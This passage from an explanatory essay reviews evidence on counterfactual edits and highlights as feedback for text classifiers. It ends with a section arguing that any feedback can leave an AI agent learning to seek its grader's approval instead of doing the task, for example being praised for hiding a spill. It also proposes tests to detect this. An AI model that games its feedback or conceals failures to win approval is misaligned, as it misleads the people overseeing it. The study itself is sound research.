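| Yelp reviews | 86.8 → 85.7 | 85.3 → 89.4 |
| Tweets | 70.6 → 73.2 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Edited film reviews | 89.3 → 91.6 | 86.1 → 95.1 |
| Inference on new kinds of text | 69.7 → 68.1 | 59.7 → 60.2 |

The columns come from different experiments with different training data, so only the changes can be compared, and only roughly. The inference edits come from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021). Edits helped more consistently on reviews, and much more on edited reviews, as expected when the test resembles the training data. Extracting the highlighted words first did even better on some test sets, reaching 92.3 on Amazon and 91.6 on Yelp, but on tweets it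 did slightly worse than using no highlights.

Highlights look better compared with edits when human effort is taken into account. In pilot studies, people took about 5 minutes to edit a review, or roughly 140 hours for the 1,700 training reviews. Kaushik and colleagues say highlights are easier to collect, and BERT did at least as well on Amazon reviews with highlights on a quarter of the training reviews (85.3) as with highlights on all of them. Nobody seems to have compared highlights and edits on the same reviews for the same amount of human time.

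Neither helped much with inference. Katakkar and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the highlights didn't. In film reviews, people highlighted only 21 per cent of the vocabulary at least once, and a word such as "amazing" usually supports the same verdict. In inference, they highlighted 80 per cent of it. Marking a feature is useful only if the feature means the same thing in the next case, but in inference the same word can support opposite verdicts in different pairs of sentences.

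### When an edit makes things worse

Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, edits that change every relevant feature and no misleading one produce a classifier that completely ignores the misleading features. This partly supports the natural conclusion that a correction helps only if it changes the intended feature and leaves rival features unchanged.

But people rarely change every relevant feature. In one example, a picture caption mentions two children eating pizza, and the claim to check is "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can make the claim false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions contain the word "two", so the program learns from this pair to ignore the number as if it were a misleading cue, even though it is relevant. The program may then accept a claim about three children.

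Joshi and He calculate that, in their model, a classifier trained with the edits does worse than one trained without them if the edited features carry less than about 77 per cent of the relevant signal. The exact figure depends on their simplifying assumptions.

The effect also appears in real data. Researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 inference examples, half of them edits of a single type. When the edits only inserted words, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 79.3 per cent on test examples made the same way. It fell from 75.2 to 67.8 per cent on examples made by swapping words, and from 69.3 to 55.0 per cent on examples made by adding or removing a negation. When the researchers included more types of edit but kept the total number of examples the same, the model did better on new kinds of text.

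Edits can also create a shortcut. Many editors inserted "not" because it was the easiest way to turn a true claim into a false one, which made negation an even stronger sign of contradiction than before. On examples designed to expose this shortcut, a model trained on edits scored 49.6 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for one trained on ordinary examples.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, had already found the same weakness with negation. Their model trained on 8,300 examples, mostly edited, did no better on new kinds of text than one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. It did better than a model trained on only the 1,700 originals, so the edits helped, but apparently no more than adding ordinary examples would have. The edited set contained about 30 per cent fewer distinct four-word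 sequences than the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues think writing a new example probably takes as long as editing an old one, in which case editing has no advantage here.

So the natural conclusion needs two changes. First, the corrections must together cover all the intended features, because a feature that nobody corrects will look irrelevant. If the coffee robot's owner wants it to keep away from both the child and the vase but only ever corrects its distance from the child, the robot will be just as close to the vase in the runs the owner likes as in the runs they're paired with. Second, "only if" is too strong, since a correction that changes other things can still be useful. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, had a language model change the sentiment of reviews along with much of the wording. In some settings, training on these loose edits worked better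 than training on people's minimal ones. Varying the misleading features can break a correlation, just as keeping them fixed does.

Highlights have a related but milder weakness. If someone forgets to highlight a relevant word, the program may give that word too little weight, but it doesn't receive a pair of examples suggesting that the word makes no difference.

### When approval becomes the goal

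Every kind of feedback has a "No" in the last column of the table of ambiguities. Suppose the intended goal is to do the task, and the rival goal is to get approval from whoever gives the feedback. When that person judges correctly, both goals call for the same behaviour, so the feedback fits them equally well and the ratio is 1. When the person makes a mistake, such as praising a run that hid a spill, the feedback fits the rival goal better and the ratio falls below 1. More careful feedback can bring the ratio back to 1 but not above it. Giving a reason doesn't help, because an agent seeking approval can treat the reason as information about what earns approval.

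This argument shows only that the feedback can't rule out an agent learning to seek approval, not that the agent will. Which goal it learns depends on what is easier to learn and on what the agent knows. A coffee robot that has no representation of its owner's opinions can't seek the owner's approval, but a large language model could, because it has learned a great deal about people and graders.

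To find out which goal a model has learned, researchers would need cases where the two goals call for different behaviour. They could convince the model that its grader wants one thing and its users another, then see which of them it tries to please. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether the tendency grows.

The usual defence against a wrong goal is to vary the training cases. This is how a robot learns to tell the rug from the child, since keeping off rugs works in only some houses. Variety may not remove the goal of seeking approval, and could even strengthen it, because seeking approval works wherever someone gives feedback.

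No experiment seems to show that any kind of feedback keeps an agent from learning the wrong goal. The best argument is for demonstrations. An agent that only imitates recordings is never graded on its own behaviour, so training doesn't strengthen whatever pleased the person watching. It can still learn the demonstrator's mistakes and shortcuts like the brake light. And developers of language models usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which does grade the model's own behaviour.
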